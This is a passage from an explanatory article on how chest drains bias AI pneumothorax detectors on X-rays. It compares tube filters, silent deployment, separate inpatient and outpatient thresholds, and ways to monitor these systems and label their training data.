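| B: four patches | 0.932 | 0.878 | 0.946 |
| C: outline | 0.921 | 0.927 | 0.919 |
| A and C together | 0.952 | 0.953 | 0.952 |
| A, B and C together | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.960 |

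The highest-scoring combination depends on the target. All three models together score highest overall, but A and C without B are slightly ahead on images without tubes, the only ones that matter if the system will discard the rest. With 39 tube-free positives, a difference of 0.005 is far too small to base a choice on. The larger gap for Model B shows that cropping an image to parts of the lung doesn't necessarily remove the drain's influence.

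The tube detector had an AUC of 0.977 for standard tubes and 0.987 for pigtail catheters, which are thinner and have a curled end. Graf and colleagues used it to look for pneumothoraces that radiologists had missed. Their system raised an alert if it detected a pneumothorax but no tube, and a language tool found no mention of a pneumothorax in the written report. They excluded images with a tube because they reasoned that somebody must already know about a pneumothorax or another problem around the lung.

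The system flagged 62 of 20,000 studies. A radiologist reviewed these and confirmed nine missed pneumothoraces, about one for every seven alerts. That seems a small amount of work to find nine patients. Nobody reviewed the other 19,938 studies, so the number of misses the system failed to find is unknown.

The tube filter probably removes fewer known cases than it seems to. If a patient has a drain for a pneumothorax and air is still visible, the radiologist will usually have mentioned it in the report, and the language tool will already have excluded the study. The filter mainly affects studies that show a tube but have no mention of pneumothorax in the report. Many of those patients have a fluid drain or a re-expanded lung, and the filter prevents false alarms caused by the tubing. But it also hides any pneumothorax that a radiologist overlooked beside a fluid drain, which is the kind of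 case the search was meant to find.

### Flagging only unexpected cases

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes more of the patient's situation into account. The model runs in a 12-hospital system based in Chicago and drafts a report for each X-ray from the current images, one earlier study and basic details such as the reason for the examination. A second system then uses the draft to determine whether a pneumothorax needs immediate attention.

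This second system looked for urgent pneumothoraces in patients who weren't expected to have one. It recognised known or minor cases in several ways:

- The draft's wording indicated how severe the pneumothorax was and whether there was a chest tube.
- Hospital records supplied the patient's location and the reports on earlier images.
- The criteria excluded patients who had recently had chest surgery.

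From February to April 2024 the system screened 97,651 studies without showing its alerts to anyone. It flagged 78, about one a day. Radiologists confirmed a pneumothorax in 56 of them (71.8%) in their final reports, and 30 of the 78 led to a call to the clinical team. Huang and colleagues later reviewed all the reports and found 33 studies that had a pneumothorax, had led to a call and met the criteria. The system had flagged 24 of these, a sensitivity of 72.7%. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain.

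Of the 78 alerts, 72% were correct if the target is any pneumothorax, but only 24 (31%) were correct if it is an unexpected one that warrants a call. Six alerts that didn't meet the criteria still led to calls because the patient's location or earlier reports had reached the record too late for the system to use. A system that relies on records to recognise known cases can make this mistake when the records are late.

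The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, and radiologists notified the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. The time saved would be modest for most patients, but there were exceptions. An emergency department sent one patient home with a large pneumothorax and called them back six hours later. Another patient's team noticed the pneumothorax only after the patient's oxygen level fell, 11 hours after the X-ray.

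With only 33 cases, the system's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. The estimate also counts only the pneumothoraces that radiologists found. If a radiologist missed one that the system had flagged, the alert counted as false and the case was left out of the 33. Treating a chest tube as a sign that staff already know about the pneumothorax could also cause a failed drain to be missed.

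### Leaving drained patients out of development

A simpler approach is to remove images with drains before training. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, from National Taiwan University Hospital, describes a model developed this way, with such images also removed from testing. The paper notes that about half of the pneumothorax images used for an earlier model showed a drain, and suggests that the model may have mistaken the drain for a sign of pneumothorax.

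Both systems had high AUCs, but their error rates differed at their chosen thresholds. One detected 69% of pneumothoraces and wrongly flagged 1% of images without one, while the other detected 93% and wrongly flagged 7%. For small pneumothoraces, the sensitivities were 41% and 83%, respectively.

Excluding patients with chest drains from training and testing prevents a model from learning to rely on drains. But the model also can't learn to tell a tube across the chest from the edge of a lung, and the test doesn't show how it will respond to tubes. The exclusion makes sense if the hospital will also exclude these patients when it uses the model, for instance with a tube detector like IBM's.

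The next trial of this work doesn't appear to do that. *Clinical and Economic Evaluation of a Real-Time Chest X-Ray Computer-Aided Detection System* (Tsai, Chu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in 18 intensive care units at three hospitals, running from January 2026 to December 2027. Doctors in half the units will see the software's results. The protocol excludes patients in isolation wards and infant intensive care, but not patients with chest drains, who are common in intensive care.

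One of the trial's outcomes is the time until a doctor places a drain for a pneumothorax. This is a suitable measure for new cases that need a drain, but placing one sooner doesn't help a patient who didn't need it. The main outcome is deaths, but the software also checks the position of breathing and feeding tubes, so a fall in deaths wouldn't show whether the pneumothorax alerts had helped.

### Separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients

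A hospital can also keep the model and change the score that triggers an alert. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) calculated separate thresholds for inpatients and outpatients in Munich. They estimated sensitivity on 563 emergency department X-rays, selected to include many with disease, and counted alerts on the hospital's upright chest X-rays from 2018. They lowered each threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share of images flagged.

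| Pneumothorax threshold | Outpatient images flagged | Inpatient images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.079 (chosen for outpatients) | 20.4% | 33.5% |
| 0.191 (chosen for inpatients) | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| 0.208 (vendor's default) | 4.6% | 12.4% |

By this rule, the vendor's default threshold was nearly right for inpatients, but the outpatient threshold was much lower and produced over four times as many outpatient alerts as the default. It is unclear whether the lower threshold would find more pneumothoraces. A radiologist checked 200 outpatient images, but only about five showed a pneumothorax, and the measured sensitivity was 80% at all three thresholds.

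The rule also allows about five times as many extra alerts per additional case detected in outpatients as in inpatients. About 2.5% of the outpatients and 12.5% of the inpatients had a pneumothorax. In 10,000 outpatient images, one percentage point of sensitivity is 2.5 cases and one percentage point of alerts is 100 alerts, so the rule allows up to 40 extra alerts for each additional case. For inpatients, it allows up to eight.

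Part of that difference may be justified, because doctors are more likely to know about an inpatient's pneumothorax already. But hospital status is a crude proxy for treatment status. An inpatient who has just developed a pneumothorax after a biopsy gets the same higher threshold as one who is on the third day with a drain. Rudolph and colleagues don't split their results by drain status. If a quarter of the additional inpatient cases were untreated, eight extra alerts per case would become 32 per untreated case, which is much closer to the outpatient figure.

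### Matching the target to the use

The same hospital may need several targets. The table suggests one for each of four uses.

| Use | What to look for | Costly error | What a drain should do to the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Pneumothorax that nobody has treated | Missing a large one | Lower the priority only for the pneumothorax it is treating |
| Intensive-care follow-up | Pneumothorax that calls for a change in care | Overlooking a failing drain | Prompt a comparison with the last image |
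| Check after drain removal | Air that has increased since the last image | Missing air that is building up again | The drain is gone, but its removal should prompt a comparison |
| Search for past misses | Pneumothorax missing from the report | Dismissing a real miss, or flagging too many images to review | Remove the alert only if the record shows that staff knew |

In emergency triage, most new patients have no drain, so the untreated and action targets mostly give the same labels. A false alarm takes up a minute or two of a radiologist's time, which is a reason to set a low threshold. The main danger is that a model will give a patient a lower score because no drain is visible.

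A target that counts only untreated cases fits intensive care worst, because suppressing alerts for every patient with a drain would hide those whose drain has failed. The harm is limited if the software can only move images up the queue. Annalise.ai's product, for instance, never lowers a study's existing priority, so a patient with a drain and no alert would wait no longer than the ordinary queue requires, though that may still be too long for someone on a ventilator.

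A model that relies on a drain can mislead staff after the drain is removed. With the figures from the earlier example of a faint line, its estimate would fall from 68% to 6% when the drain came out, even if the lung looked the same. Staff who followed the score from day to day would think the patient had improved. An alert for any visible air would also be a poor solution, because most of the air that remains after removal needs no treatment. The useful measurement is the change in the amount of air, which requires at least two images.

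A search for past misses is less urgent, so staff can spend more time on each alert and look up why a drain is there. It could include patients with drains whose reports mention no pneumothorax, perhaps as a separate list, instead of excluding them as IBM's system did.

### What to monitor

Once the software is in use, the hospital should track its results separately for images with and without a drain, among both positives and negatives, because an overall figure can change even when the model hasn't. Suppose the software catches 95% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 70% of those without. If 80% of cases have a drain, overall sensitivity is 90%. If treatment practice changes and only 20% have a drain, it falls to 75%, and someone looking only at the total would conclude that the software had deteriorated. A rising share of cases with a drain would raise overall sensitivity and could hide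 a real decline.

The important cases are rare, so it is hard to measure how many a hospital misses. The 33 that Huang and colleagues found in 80 days come to about 150 a year across 12 hospitals, or 12 or 13 per hospital. One extra miss therefore lowers a hospital's measured sensitivity for the year by about eight percentage points. Hospitals would need to pool their results or wait years for a reliable figure. In the meantime, they can track numbers that don't require a radiologist's review, such as the share of images flagged among those with a drain and those without, how many pneumothorax patients get a drain, and how soon they get it. A sudden change in any of these is a reason to check a sample of images.

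Successful alerts also change the data used to train the next version. Suppose a radiologist misses a small pneumothorax at 8 a.m., a second X-ray at 7 p.m. shows that it has grown, and a doctor inserts a drain. The archive will contain one image wrongly labelled negative, one correctly labelled image of an untreated pneumothorax, and then several images with a drain. If an alert had led to a drain at 9 a.m., the first image would be labelled correctly, but the archive would have no image of the larger, untreated pneumothorax.

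Faster treatment could leave fewer images of untreated pneumothoraces. If the 100 in the archive of 10,000 fell to 50 while the 400 with a drain stayed the same, the share of positives with a drain would rise from 80% to 89%. The drain would then be an even stronger cue for a model retrained on those images. The share could also fall, if the software finds many small pneumothoraces that doctors decide only to watch.

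Labels based on what clinicians did are even more vulnerable. Huang and colleagues counted a case as a target only if it had led to a call. With live alerts, a radiologist might make a call because of the alert, and that call would then help confirm that the alert was right. Their study avoided this problem by running the system silently. The trial by Tsai and colleagues can avoid it while the software is in use, because the software will also analyse images from the control units without showing doctors the results. A hospital could do something similar by hiding the alerts in a few wards or for a few weeks, if it considers that safe, and by recording when each alert, X-ray and drain occurred. Developers could then separate the images taken before anyone acted from those taken afterwards.

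Doctors in the Taiwanese trial can also report whether the software's diagnosis was accurate, and the developers may use this feedback to refine the software. For an X-ray showing a drain and two centimetres of air, a doctor would say the diagnosis was correct, and the next model would learn the presence target again. If doctors were also asked whether the alert told them anything new, their answers would provide the labels needed for a better target.
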